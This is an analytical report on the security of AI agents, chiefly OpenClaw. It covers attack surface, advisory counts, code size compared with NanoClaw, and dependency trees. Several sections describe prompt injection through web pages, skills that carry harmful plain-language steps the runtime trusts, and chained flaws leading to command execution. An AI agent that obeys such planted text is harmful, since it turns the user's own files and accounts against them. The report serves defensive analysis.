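# Attack surface and malware risk in AI agents built on many dependencies and plugins

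## What an AI agent is made of and where it can be attacked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides on actions and ordinary software carries them out. While a chatbot only returns text, an agent can also run a command, edit a file, open a web page or send a message, then use the result in its next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents built mainly for programming. OpenClaw, an open-source project that the developer Peter Steinberger began in November 2025, is a general personal assistant. People install it on their own computer and talk to it through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app. All three can work with the files and accounts of the person who installed them, and all accept extensions written by strangers.

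A system's *attack surface* is the set of points where an attacker can put input, code or instructions into it. An agent's attack surface includes network connections and program bugs, as with any software. It also includes text the agent reads, such as a paragraph of English in a downloaded file. A *supply-chain attack* reaches its victims through software they chose to install or update.

### From a chat message to a command

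Suppose an OpenClaw user sends a WhatsApp message asking the agent to move the invoices in their Downloads folder to a new folder for the accountant. OpenClaw's WhatsApp adapter receives the message. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that OpenClaw has 15 such adapters, one per messaging platform, and that each separately checks the sender against a list of permitted people. By default, a stranger who messages the assistant on most channels gets a pairing code instead of an answer, according to the *Security* page of OpenClaw's documentation.

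The adapter passes the message to the Gateway, a continuously running process that connects the other parts. The Gateway authenticates each connection and queues messages from the same conversation. In a regular installation, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on.

Next, the agent runtime, which manages the exchange with the model, assembles the model's input. In OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, this input includes a base prompt, a prompt about the available skills, a set of context files and any settings for the particular run. The earlier conversation is also included. Everything the model processes makes up its *context window*. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, but users can also connect one that runs locally.

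The model returns either a reply or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as the shell tool and a command that lists PDF files. According to OpenClaw's *Tools and Plugins*, tools are the agent's only way to do anything beyond generating text. The runtime checks that the arguments have the right form. It handles some calls itself, such as reading a file or fetching a web page, and forwards commands through the Gateway to a separate process on the user's machine. That process compares the command with an allowlist, checks whether it needs approval, and runs it. Depending on the configuration, the command runs in a Docker container (an isolated environment with its own file system) or directly in the user's shell. The output returns to the context window, and the model requests another command. This repeats until the invoices have been moved and a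 confirmation appears in WhatsApp.

By default, OpenClaw does not ask the user to confirm a shell command before running it. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user, not a vulnerability in itself. It attributes most failures to cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." The choice is understandable, since an assistant that asks permission for each of forty file operations saves its user little work. But it gives anyone who can influence the model's input a fair chance of influencing which commands the shell runs.

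Suwansathit and colleagues count ten interfaces where an attacker can interact with the system. Six lie directly on the message's path: the chat adapters, the Gateway's network connection, the dispatch of tool calls, the command allowlist, the container boundary, and the host machine's shell and file system. Three more are the context window, the link to the model provider, and the messages between cooperating agents. Users deliberately open the tenth, the channel through which skills and plugins arrive.

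### Three bodies of code

OpenClaw's maintainers and contributors wrote the agent's own code, which consists of the Gateway, the adapters and the runtime. This code is only part of what runs when a message comes in.

OpenClaw depends on packages written by other people. Its *Gateway architecture* lists Baileys as the library it uses for WhatsApp and grammY as the one for Telegram. The packages a project lists as requirements are its *direct dependencies*. These usually need other packages, which may need still more, and the installer fetches all of these *transitive dependencies* too. An agent's maintainers choose its direct dependencies and can inspect the transitive ones, which other developers chose. OpenClaw is a JavaScript project, so most of its packages come from npm, the main public registry for that language. Any library the Gateway loads runs inside the Gateway's process and can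 access whatever that process can.

The third body of code is the *add-ons*, which users choose themselves. An add-on is any third-party extension of an agent, and four kinds matter most.

A *skill* is a folder that an agent loads to learn a task. It contains a file of plain-language instructions, SKILL.md, and often scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Its example, a skill for PDF documents, includes a Python script that extracts form fields and a second instruction file that the model opens only when there is a form to fill in.

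A *plugin* is a package that adds code, skills or tools to an agent. In OpenClaw, a plugin can add a new chat channel or model provider, and users can install one from the project's own registry, npm, a git repository or a local folder. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format that lets one server work with many agents. An *editor extension* adds functions to a code editor such as VS Code, and many coding agents come as extensions.

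People find add-ons in *marketplaces*, which are public registries such as skills.sh and ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw. A single command installs a skill from ClawHub, and publishing one can be about as easy. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which gathered skills from public code repositories without mandatory security review.

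In practice the three bodies of code overlap. A plugin can contain skills. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, a skill's metadata can list other programs it needs and how to get them, through a package manager or a direct download. One add-on may therefore bring in dependencies that the agent's maintainers have never seen.

Any of this code can be *malicious*, meaning that it exists to do harm, or *vulnerable*, meaning that it has a flaw others could use. A skill that sends the user's passwords to its author is malicious, while one that downloads the newest version of some package every time it runs is vulnerable, because harm would follow only if somebody tampered with the package. Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish authors who mean harm, attackers who take over a previously harmless skill, and careless developers. However, their scanner could not reliably tell intent from negligence,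 and they use "vulnerability" for both. Treating the share of "vulnerable" skills in such work as the share of malware therefore overstates the amount of malware.

### The user's access

Desktop operating systems assign permissions mostly to user accounts rather than individual programs. A script that a user starts can generally read that user's documents, the keys used to log in to remote servers, and the files in which developer tools store their access tokens. An agent that the user starts can read the same files, and so can a script that the agent starts. A skill therefore inherits its user's privileges, because the agent runs the skill's code with the permissions it already has. A container can prevent this if the user has set one up.

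Plugins run inside the OpenClaw process with the same operating-system privileges, according to the project's advisory, which Vulners lists as *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary*. When a user configures a secret key for a skill, OpenClaw puts the key in the host process's environment variables for the length of the agent's run, then restores the earlier environment. Any plugin in that process can read the key during the run.

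Like agent skills, npm packages and editor plugins execute code without restriction, while browser extensions run in a sandbox, according to a comparison by Liu and colleagues. Hostile npm packages were a serious risk on developers' laptops long before skills existed. Agents differ in degree, but the differences add up. The same comparison rates skills highest for autonomy, and the agent loads and runs them as a task requires, so a person has fewer chances to review actions beforehand. A personal assistant also has access to more than a typical program does, because it needs the user's chats, files and online accounts to be useful.

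Approval at installation also offers little protection. Liu and colleagues describe a "consent gap" between what users approve and what a skill does. Users accept the skill as a whole, normally based on its description, and it can then read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. More prompts would help only up to a point, because people who see many of them stop reading them.

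### Instructions that act as code

The other difference has no close parallel in older software. In a conventional program, a manual that says to delete a folder has no effect until a person follows the instruction. When an agent reads the same sentence, it enters the context window, and the model may treat it as part of its task and call a tool that deletes the folder. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, code determines how a traditional application behaves, whereas in an agent the model's output is itself a control signal. The runtime receives a well-formed request to run a command but has no way to determine whether the user's wishes or planted text led the model to make it.

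A skill can do harm without containing any code. Its author can write the harmful step in English, and the agent carries it out with its legitimate tools. A scanner that inspects only the scripts in the skill's folder would miss it.

An installed skill ordinarily adds a sentence or two from its author to the model's input in every session, even if the user never calls the skill. At startup, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. If the model selects a skill as relevant to the task, it reads the full SKILL.md, then any further files it needs. Anthropic calls this progressive disclosure, and its purpose is to save space. In OpenClaw, each eligible skill adds only 97 characters to the prompt, plus the length of its name, description and file location.

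Text can also reach the model from web pages, e-mails and documents. Hiding instructions in such material is called *prompt injection*. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize a web page, and the page contains a hidden instruction to disclose the rest of the agent's context. This attack works only if the model mistakes data for instructions. A skill's author can skip that step, because the runtime treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions. The maintainers, however, advise users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them, so users have to check for themselves the skills that the runtime will trust.

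Text affects a model less predictably than code affects a processor. A processor executes every valid instruction it receives, but a model may overlook a suspicious instruction, misread it or refuse it, and text that works against one model can fail against another. This makes attacks harder to carry out at scale, but also harder to rule out, because no one can trace what a paragraph will do to a model the way a programmer traces a function. When OpenClaw's founder announced the project's current name, he called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry and urged users to choose strong models. In their trust model, the project's maintainers assume that someone will manipulate the language model, and they tell users to limit what the manipulation can achieve.

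### Late 2025 and early 2026

The add-ons are as recent as the agents. Anthropic introduced skills for its own products on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. An Anthropic product manager told VentureBeat that Microsoft had by then adopted the format in VS Code and GitHub, as had several coding agents, including Cursor and Goose. That same month, Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, of which 31,132 remained after they removed duplicates, placeholders and other unsuitable entries.

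OpenClaw's first version dates from 24 November 2025. Willison (2026) traced the title line of the project's README file through its version history and found that it began as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages. It became CLAWDIS on 3 December and Clawdbot on 4 January 2026. Many accounts give Clawdbot as the original name, perhaps because the assistant's lobster persona, Clawd, does date from November. Anthropic then objected to the name's similarity to its trademark, Claude. According to OpenClaw's own chronicle, the project became Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January.

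The agent already had more than 100,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on GitHub, according to the announcement of its last renaming, and Wang and colleagues reported over 330,000 in May. ClawHub grew alongside it within weeks, and attackers soon targeted it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, dates the first published findings of malicious campaigns there to February 2026. By then, researchers were also examining the agent's own code. The first wave of security advisories began on 31 January, one day after the project took its present name.

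## How the size of an agent's own code affects its security

Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, security researchers filed 470 advisories against OpenClaw. An advisory describes a flaw in a program and normally names the version that fixes it. OpenClaw was by then very large for a program only a few months old, and its critics link the number of advisories to its size. They make two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that more code may hold more flaws and give attackers more ways in. The second is that more code is harder to review, so flaws survive longer and users have to trust code that perhaps nobody has read in full. One claim can hold without the other, so a large program with excellent reviewers may be safer than a short, readable one that nobody has reviewed.

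### Counting the ways in

In 2003, Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting a system's attack opportunities instead of its bugs or its vulnerability reports. They wanted to tell whether one version of a system was more exposed than another. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing later turned the idea into a formal metric. It starts from entry points and exit points, the places where data passes between a system and its surroundings, and it covers three kinds of resource: methods (functions that take in or send out data), channels (such as a network connection) and data items (such as a file that outsiders can also write to). Each resource $x$ gets a ratio $r(x)$ of the damage an attacker could do with it to the effort of reaching it. The attack surface is then three sums, over the methods $M$, the channels $C$ and the data items $D$:

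$$\left\langle \sum_{m \in M} r(m),\ \sum_{c \in C} r(c),\ \sum_{d \in D} r(d) \right\rangle$$

A function's privileges largely determine how much damage an attacker can do through it, so a function that runs as the system's administrator adds more to the attack surface than one that runs as an ordinary user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a function with the user's full privileges has a damage potential of 3. If any stranger can reach it, the effort is 1 and the ratio of damage potential to effort is 3. If an attacker must first get onto a list of approved senders, the effort might be 3, and the ratio drops to 1. Checking the list adds code to the program but reduces its attack surface.

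Lines of code are therefore a rough stand-in, because a line count gives the same weight to code that handles messages from strangers and to code that outside data never reaches. But among programs that do similar jobs, the count tends to rise with the number of channels and entry points, and anyone can produce it in a minute. Calculating the full metric for OpenClaw would require tracing outside data through hundreds of thousands of lines that change daily to find which functions it can reach.

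### The 470 advisories by component

A coordinated audit produced 73 of the advisories by 16 February, another 150 followed in the last twelve days of that month, and 247 more arrived by mid-April. Suwansathit and colleagues assigned each one to an OpenClaw interface, first for a February snapshot of 190 and then for all 470.

| Component | February 2026 | April 2026 | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
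| Gateway connection | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat adapters | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy (allowlist and approvals) | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Dispatch of tool calls | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugin and skill distribution | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Link to the model provider | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |

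The Gateway has the most advisories, and 54 of its 121 are rated critical or high in severity. Its position in the system can explain this, but breadth can't, because the Gateway is a single component. The other parts rely on it to decide who may do what, so an error there has wide consequences, and researchers have good reason to look there first. A metric weighted by privilege would capture this, unlike a line count.

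OpenClaw's support for many messaging platforms explains many of its chat-adapter advisories, because each adapter runs its own check on the sender. Messaging platforms give each account a permanent identifier and a display name or username that its owner can change. The adapters for Telegram, Nextcloud Talk, Google Chat, Discord, Matrix and several other platforms accepted the changeable name as proof of identity. Each adapter's developer made this convenient choice separately. The Telegram adapter had an automated test to confirm that matching by username worked. The fix reversed that test, which now confirms that OpenClaw blocks a message when only the username matches.

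This one misunderstanding led to 13 advisories. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared function for checking identity would have prevented all of them. With that design, OpenClaw could have supported the same 15 platforms with at most one advisory of this type, although a mistake in the shared function would have exposed every platform at once. Ten more advisories arose in a similar way, when adapters failed to verify that an incoming notice really came from the messaging platform. These counts come from the 35 chat-adapter advisories in the February snapshot. The paper does not break down the 84 that followed, so it is unclear whether they are as repetitive.

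The command policy drew many advisories because of one faulty assumption in a single component. Its code assumed it could tell what a command would do from its text, but a shell accepts many ways of writing the same instruction, and researchers kept finding new ones. A shorter program built on the same assumption would have had much the same problem.

The fixes only partly support the idea that smaller code is safer. Most of the chat-adapter repairs removed code, usually the branch that accepted a changeable name. But the repair for a flaw that let an agent escape its container added 691 lines and removed 6, because OpenClaw had never checked the container's settings.

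Flaws can also combine. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three advisories, each of moderate or high severity by itself, that together let an attacker without credentials run commands on the user's machine. Each check had looked reasonable within its own component, but no part of OpenClaw examined the whole attack path. Ten interfaces form 45 possible pairs, and twenty would form 190, so the opportunities for such failures can grow faster than the code. This is probably the best argument that bigger agents are less secure, though it concerns the connections between components more than the number of lines of code.

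The 28 advisories for plugin and skill distribution record flaws in OpenClaw itself, so they don't measure malware. The number of hostile skills in a marketplace could grow without adding an entry to the table.

### OpenClaw and NanoClaw

The best-known argument for small agents comes from Gavriel Cohen, a software engineer whose personal assistant, NanoClaw, competes with OpenClaw. He released it on 31 January 2026 in reaction to OpenClaw's size and the way it runs directly on the user's machine. The company NanoCo now maintains NanoClaw and has raised $12 million to sell assistants to workplaces.

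NanoClaw and OpenClaw are both written in TypeScript. On 30 October 2026, NanoClaw's home page listed 200 files, about 29,300 lines of code and 12 direct dependencies for NanoClaw, and 3,680 files, 434,453 lines and 70 direct dependencies for OpenClaw. If these figures are accurate, OpenClaw has about fifteen times as many lines.

The ratio of fifteen compares NanoClaw in October with OpenClaw in March at the latest, because *NanoClaw vs OpenClaw* (Chen, 2026), last updated on 18 March, already quotes the OpenClaw figures of 434,453 lines and 3,680 files from NanoClaw's site. Other counts from around that time are larger. *How OpenClaw Scaled to 1M Lines Of Vibe Code In 3 Months* (Brakalo) gives almost a million lines. *OpenClaw Scores a C. The Most-Starred Project on GitHub Has Real Problems* (2026), by Octokraft, a company that sells code analysis, gives 1.1 million for the version of 15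 March. Of those, 480,598 are tests, which leaves roughly 620,000 lines. NanoClaw counts only the TypeScript that runs in normal use, which may explain the remaining gap, or its count may already have been old in March.

NanoClaw's size has changed even more in proportion. In February, VentureBeat put its core logic at roughly 500 lines. On 21 February, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the core engine at about 4,000 lines in a post quoted in *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (Willison, 2026). A week later, *Don't trust AI agents* (Cohen, 2026) gave a figure of about 3,000 lines, and by 18 March NanoClaw's site listed about 3,900 lines in 15 files.

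The jump from 500 to 4,000 lines within one month mostly reflects what people chose to count. VirtusLab, a software company that reviewed the project in its first weeks, reported 500 lines of core code and about 35,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) for the whole code base. If the whole code base were only 500 lines, each would average 70 tokens, which is far too long for ordinary code, so the full program must already have had several thousand lines.

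NanoClaw's code has since grown from 3,000 or 3,900 lines to 29,300, an increase of between seven and ten times in about eight months. It grew even though Cohen wrote in February that the project accepted only bug fixes, security fixes and simplifications, and that its core was getting smaller. The release notes that NanoClaw (2026) has published since then list templates for new agents with their own scheduled tasks, a choice of systems for handling credentials, automatic recovery from interrupted upgrades, and a layer that would let other container software replace Docker. People presumably wanted most of these features, and the same kind of demand made OpenClaw large.

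### Advisories per thousand lines

Dividing the number of flaws by the lines of code is one way to test whether more code means more flaws. OpenClaw has 470 advisories for 434 thousand lines, or about 1.1 per thousand lines. At the same density, NanoClaw's 29.3 thousand lines would have about 32 advisories.

Neither figure means much, because the line count and the number of advisories both depend on what is counted. Dividing by Octokraft's 620,000 lines lowers OpenClaw's density to about 0.8 advisories per thousand lines, and dividing by all 1.1 million lines lowers it to 0.4. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) found that public trackers listed just over 100 OpenClaw advisories by April, and that vendors who applied other rules reported larger totals. A hundred advisories over 434,453 lines gives about 0.2 per thousand. The advisories also run to mid-April, while the line count stopped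 by mid-March.

The bigger problem with comparing advisories to code size is that the number of advisories depends on how much attention a program gets. OpenClaw had more than 360,000 GitHub stars and 1,800 contributors by late April, according to Li and colleagues, and a researcher who found a flaw in it could expect press coverage. The second wave brought about twice as many advisories as the first, in fewer days, and the code is unlikely to have doubled in that time. A program that nobody examines has no advisories, however many flaws it contains. An advisory also usually describes a flaw that someone has since repaired, so the ratio doesn't show whether a program with a high count has fewer flaws left or may have had a great many to begin with.

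NanoClaw has also had security flaws. Until August 2026, the approval card for a new MCP server showed only the server's name and command, so users could approve settings they had never seen. The October release stopped agents from redirecting file operations outside their own folders. It also fixed a flaw in the limits on administrator commands, where the software restricted a command under one name but accepted it under others. OpenClaw, whose code base is many times the size of NanoClaw's, had a similar flaw because its command policy identified commands by their text.

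A fairer test would have the same reviewers spend the same number of hours on each program and would count distinct causes instead of advisories, so the 13 identity advisories would count as one.

### How long the code takes to read

The claim about review is easier to check because NanoClaw's supporters give specific times. VentureBeat reported that a person or a second AI could audit the whole system in about eight minutes. Cohen wrote that a competent developer could review it in an afternoon. In October, the home page still listed the review time as "an afternoon" for NanoClaw and one to two weeks for OpenClaw.

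The calculation uses a reading speed of 400 lines an hour for a careful reviewer, which is an assumed round number and not a measured rate. It counts an afternoon as four hours and a working week as forty.

| Code | Lines | Hours at 400 lines an hour | Time its supporters give | Speed this implies (lines an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoClaw core, February 2026 | 500 | 1.3 | 8 minutes | 3,750 |
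| NanoClaw, 28 February 2026 | 3,000 | 7.5 | an afternoon | 750 |
| NanoClaw, 18 March 2026 | 3,900 | 9.8 | 8 minutes | 29,250 |
| NanoClaw, 30 October 2026 | 29,300 | 73 | an afternoon | 7,300 |
| OpenClaw, March 2026 or earlier | 434,453 | 1,090 | 1–2 weeks | 5,400–10,900 |

In February, "an afternoon" was a fair if slightly optimistic estimate of the time needed to read NanoClaw's code. By October, a careful reading would take 73 hours, or nearly two working weeks, and finishing in an afternoon would mean reading two lines every second. At twice the assumed reading rate, it would still take 37 hours, most of a working week. At Cohen's own rate of 3,000 lines per afternoon, the October version would take about ten afternoons.

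The stated reason for keeping NanoClaw small was that users could read every line. A developer could learn the architecture without reading all the code, by spending an afternoon following a message from the chat app to the agent and back. That has some value, but it would be unlikely to reveal a gap like the one in NanoClaw's administrator commands.

Reading OpenClaw's code at 400 lines an hour would take one person 27 working weeks, and the code keeps changing. Willison (2026) noted 10,000 commits (recorded sets of changes) from 600 contributors in its first three months. Octokraft counted more than 11,000 changes in about eight weeks before 15 March. If that pace had continued, about 37,000 more changes would have been made before the reader finished. No individual user can seriously review OpenClaw. A team of two could review the October version of NanoClaw in a week, so its advantage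 is large even though the advertised times are wrong.

Software can read code much faster than people can, which weakens the argument from reading time for both projects. VirtusLab pointed out that a coding agent could read all of NanoClaw at once, because its 35,000 tokens filled only 17% of Claude Code's context window at the time. At the same number of tokens per line, the October version would be about 260,000 tokens, more than that window held. An agent can still read it in parts, as it can any larger program. Octokraft ran automated analysis over all of OpenClaw and listed 3,592 issues, 44 of them found by a language model. Those 44 included the lack of isolation between plugins and the Gateway, a design problem that the simpler tools had missed. However, Octokraft gives no false-alarm rate, and a person still has to decide which issues matter.

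### Trust in the reviewers

Few people worry that they haven't read their web browser's code. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, has more than 35 million lines, about eighty times NanoClaw's figure for OpenClaw. Cohen, who raises this example himself, argues that people trust Google's review process, while most open-source projects earn trust by staying small enough for outsiders to check. He says OpenClaw had neither a trusted review process nor a small enough codebase.

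This is a good reply, but it concedes a lot. If an adequate process can make 35 million lines acceptable, size matters mainly when the process is weak. The question about OpenClaw is then who reviews its changes and how well. In early 2026 the answer was discouraging. Li and colleagues found that the project had no steering committee or security response team when it opened to outside contributors. Cohen's statement that nobody had reviewed the code was probably close to true for the code as a whole, although by then the researchers behind the advisories were reading parts of it closely.

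The process has since improved. According to Octokraft, the maintainers took only days to fix each of the first eight flaws listed in the public CVE catalogue, wrote 12 automated checks to catch similar mistakes and added 315,000 lines of tests. The tests lengthen the code base, so judging security by total length would make the project look less secure. However, Octokraft also found that the tests exercise only 29% of the code's structure and that the code was less consistent after the rush of repairs.

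Brakalo examined OpenClaw at intervals of 1,000 commits and credits its survival at this size to a reorganization in January, which moved many functions into plugins. Good structure lets a reviewer study one part at a time, but it offers less protection against an attacker because OpenClaw's plugins share a process with the Gateway. The boundaries between them help programmers navigate the code but do not restrict what it can do.

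### Code that moves elsewhere

NanoClaw's code count is small partly because it excludes features that users add to their own copies. Its maintainers discourage contributors from adding features to the main code. A user who wants Telegram runs a skill, which in early versions taught a coding agent to rewrite the user's copy of the program. Cohen told VentureBeat that such a user should "rip out the WhatsApp and put in Telegram." In version 2, adapters live on a separate branch of the repository, and a skill copies the chosen modules into the user's copy, according to the project's README. Some reductions in the main code only move code elsewhere. In July 2026, NanoClaw moved two message-formatting skills, for Slack and WhatsApp, out of the main code. This cut the number of such skills there from eight to six, but anyone who connected Slack or WhatsApp still received them.

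This reduces the attack surface for someone who uses one chat app, because the program has one channel to attack and flaws in a dozen other adapters don't affect that user. Cohen says that in OpenClaw the code for unused integrations stays loaded and within an attacker's reach, but he offers no measurement. By Manadhata and Wing's reasoning, an adapter that accepts no messages adds no open channel, though other code in the process might still call its functions. So the attack surface probably shrinks by less than the line count does. A user who connects six apps to NanoClaw loses much of the reduction and has more than 29,300 lines to review.

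Customized copies also bring problems that a common code base avoids. When a coding agent rewrites the program, the result exists on one machine, and only its owner can see a mistake in it. Cohen responds that users review exactly what the agent will add before accepting it. Some will, but NanoClaw's home page also tells people they don't need to know how to code. Copying fixed modules, as version 2 does, is safer in this respect because many users run the same adapter, so a mistake one person finds can help the rest. Updates are still harder than in a uniform program. For example, the September 2026 release required users who had merged changes by hand to run an extra skill before restarting.

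Cohen has gone further and defended duplicated code. According to VirtusLab, he thinks separate copies can be safer because agents often edit a shared function without considering what else depends on it, and an agent can easily apply a correction to every copy. OpenClaw's adapters show the risk of duplicating security checks. The copies had the same error on multiple platforms, and an agent can correct them all only after somebody has noticed the error.

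The largest omission from NanoClaw's line count is the agent itself. Cohen writes that the project relies heavily on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a wrapper around Claude Code, for managing sessions, condensing long conversations and much else. In March 2026, a file published by mistake allowed outsiders to reconstruct Claude Code's source. *Mapping Claude Code*, by James' Growth Diary, puts it at 1,884 files and more than 512,000 lines, which is longer than the OpenClaw codebase in NanoClaw's comparison. NanoClaw runs this code inside a container, which limits the damage it could do, and Anthropic has paid staff to review it. A user who reads all 29,300 lines of NanoClaw's own code has still read only about a twentieth of the combined code, not counting the other packages NanoClaw installs.

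## Direct and transitive dependencies

OpenClaw's 70 direct dependencies are a small part of the packages it installs. By OpenClaw's own count, a fresh installation of release 2026.2.26, from late February, contained 645 packages. If the project had about 70 direct dependencies at the time, each one added roughly eight other packages on average.

### What a package manager does

A package manager is a program that fetches packages and puts them where other software can find them. Many JavaScript developers use npm, which has the same name as the registry, and Python developers commonly use pip.

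When someone installs OpenClaw through npm, the package manager reads the project's manifest, a file that names the direct dependencies and usually gives a range of acceptable versions for each. To resolve this list, it looks up each package's available versions in the registry, picks one within the range, reads that package's own manifest and adds any new names to the list. It repeats this until no new names appear. In a Python example from Vangala and Malik's *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026), a project declares only pandas, a library for handling tables, and pip installs five more packages. One of the five is a compatibility library that pandas doesn't request directly. It is installed because pandas needs a date library that depends on it.

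Next, npm downloads and unpacks the whole tree. So far it has only read and copied files, so a hostile package normally can't act until npm runs its *install scripts*, which are commands a package's author can include to run during installation. Honest authors use them to compile code for the user's processor or to fetch a large file. The scripts run with the privileges of the person installing, and a package five levels down the tree can include them just as a direct dependency can.

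With pip, a stranger's code can run even earlier, during dependency resolution, before the list of packages to install is complete. Most popular Python packages come ready-built, and pip only has to unpack them. But if an author has published only source code, pip must run the package's build code, sometimes just to learn what else the package needs.

None of OpenClaw's safeguards operate at this point, because the agent hasn't started. The command allowlist and approvals cover commands that the model requests, not install scripts. Installing a plugin later carries the same risk. Before release 2026.3.24, a configuration file in a local plugin could make npm run a program of the attacker's choice during installation, according to *CVE-2026-35641* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws. Reading the plugin's code after installing it would not have prevented the attack.

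Recent versions of npm are stricter about install scripts. For npm 12 and npm 11.16 or later, OpenClaw's README gives an install command with an option that permits install scripts and names only OpenClaw's own package. Scripts from its dependencies presumably stay blocked unless the user permits them too. But the agent loads its packages when it starts, and loading a package runs code in it, so blocking install scripts helps most against packages that are installed but never loaded.

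### How much a declared list expands

Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, measured the expansion for 500 popular projects, 50 from each of ten package ecosystems. The measure is an amplification factor, which divides a project's transitive dependencies by its direct ones:

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{|D_{\text{transitive}}(p)|}{\max(|D_{\text{direct}}(p)|,\ 1)}$$

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when a project $p$ has no direct dependencies. A project with 5 direct and 20 transitive dependencies has a factor of 4. The ten medians range from 0 for CocoaPods, which serves Apple's platforms, to 4 for Maven, the main Java repository. The means range from 0.32 to 24.70 because a few projects in most ecosystems have very large dependency trees. The largest npm project had 785 packages.

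*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) cites Arafat for a median of 8 to 10 transitive packages per declared package, but no ecosystem in Arafat's results has a median above 4.

Vangala and Malik gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist the same 50 programming tasks in each of four languages. They installed the resulting programs in clean containers and divided the number of installed packages by the number the agent had declared. In JavaScript this ratio averaged 11.4, with a median of 8.5. Some projects had three declared packages but more than 140 installed ones.

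| Language | Transitive per direct dependency, mean (Arafat) | Same, median (Arafat) | Installed per declared package, mean (Vangala and Malik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 4.32 | 0.96 | 11.40 |
| Python | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.06 |
| Java | 24.70 | 4.00 | 3.97 |

The JavaScript figures are closer than they look. Vangala and Malik's ratio includes the declared packages themselves, so 11.4 means about 10.4 additional packages for each declared one. In Arafat's npm sample, 40% of the projects had no direct dependencies, so their factor was zero. Without them, the mean would be 7.2. Arafat also counted the tools developers use to test and build a package, which people who install the finished package don't receive.

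For Java, the agent-written programs expanded far less than the popular projects, probably because the tasks were small and Arafat's sample included large business frameworks. So the ratio can vary between programs in the same language.

The average ratio of 11.4 also partly reflects how many dependencies the agents left out. The prompt asked them to declare every dependency, direct and transitive, so an agent that complied fully would have scored a ratio of 1, however large the tree. An earlier study, *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025), found that agents typically declared 3 packages for programs that needed an average of 37 when they ran.

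Installing an agent on a disposable machine and counting its packages is safer than estimating the total from its declared dependencies. Arafat found only a weak rank correlation (0.40) between direct and transitive dependency counts in npm, and the correlation in Maven was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Coding agents also make the list of dependencies less stable. Claude Code did each of Vangala and Malik's tasks three times, in separate conversations, and never declared the same packages all three times. A team that had reviewed one version's dependencies would have to repeat the review if it asked the agent to regenerate the program. Models also sometimes name packages that don't exist. Ding and Stevens point out that an attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install the package.

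### Packages that many agents share

Developers often build agents from frameworks, toolkits with ready-made parts for calling models and tools. In *ADK Arena*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for links among 51 Python frameworks by comparing the packages each one declares with those its code imports. They found 54 links, excluding imports in tests and examples. LangChain, a widely used framework, was the most common target, with links from 14 others, followed by LlamaIndex with 10. Eighteen frameworks had no links.

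Only 6 of the 54 links were both declared and imported, and 5 of those led to LangChain. Another 40 were imported but not declared, and 8 were declared but not imported. Huang and colleagues treat the undeclared links as hidden fragility, since a program stops with an error if it tries to import a missing package.

An undeclared link is less useful to an attacker than a declared one, because the package manager doesn't install the undeclared package automatically. Many of the undeclared imports are probably connectors for people who already use both frameworks. The package manager would automatically install a hostile release of LangChain with the five frameworks that declare and import it. The release would affect the other nine mainly where somebody had also installed LangChain. However, a security tool that reads only declared dependencies would miss those nine links.

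Some packages that are not agent frameworks themselves are better targets for an attacker. Of the 51 frameworks, 38 require pydantic, which checks that data has the expected form; 24 require OpenAI's client library; and 23 require requests, which fetches web pages. These packages get less attention than LangChain in discussions of agents, but more frameworks depend on them.

Developers who combine frameworks install the packages of each. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025), which examined 1,575 agent projects, found that combining frameworks is now the most common approach. When frameworks share dependencies, these developers have fewer libraries to trust. For example, if three frameworks use the same library for checking data, a developer who combines them has to trust one such library instead of three.

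A simple model shows why fewer packages help. Suppose, with an invented number, that each package has a probability $q$ of 1 in 10,000 of publishing a hostile release in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of $n$ packages does so is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

This is about 6.2% for 645 packages and 3.0% for 300. Sharing dependencies lowers $n$ for each user, but it also means that one hostile release can affect many users at once. A hostile release of pydantic, for example, could affect the users of 38 frameworks.

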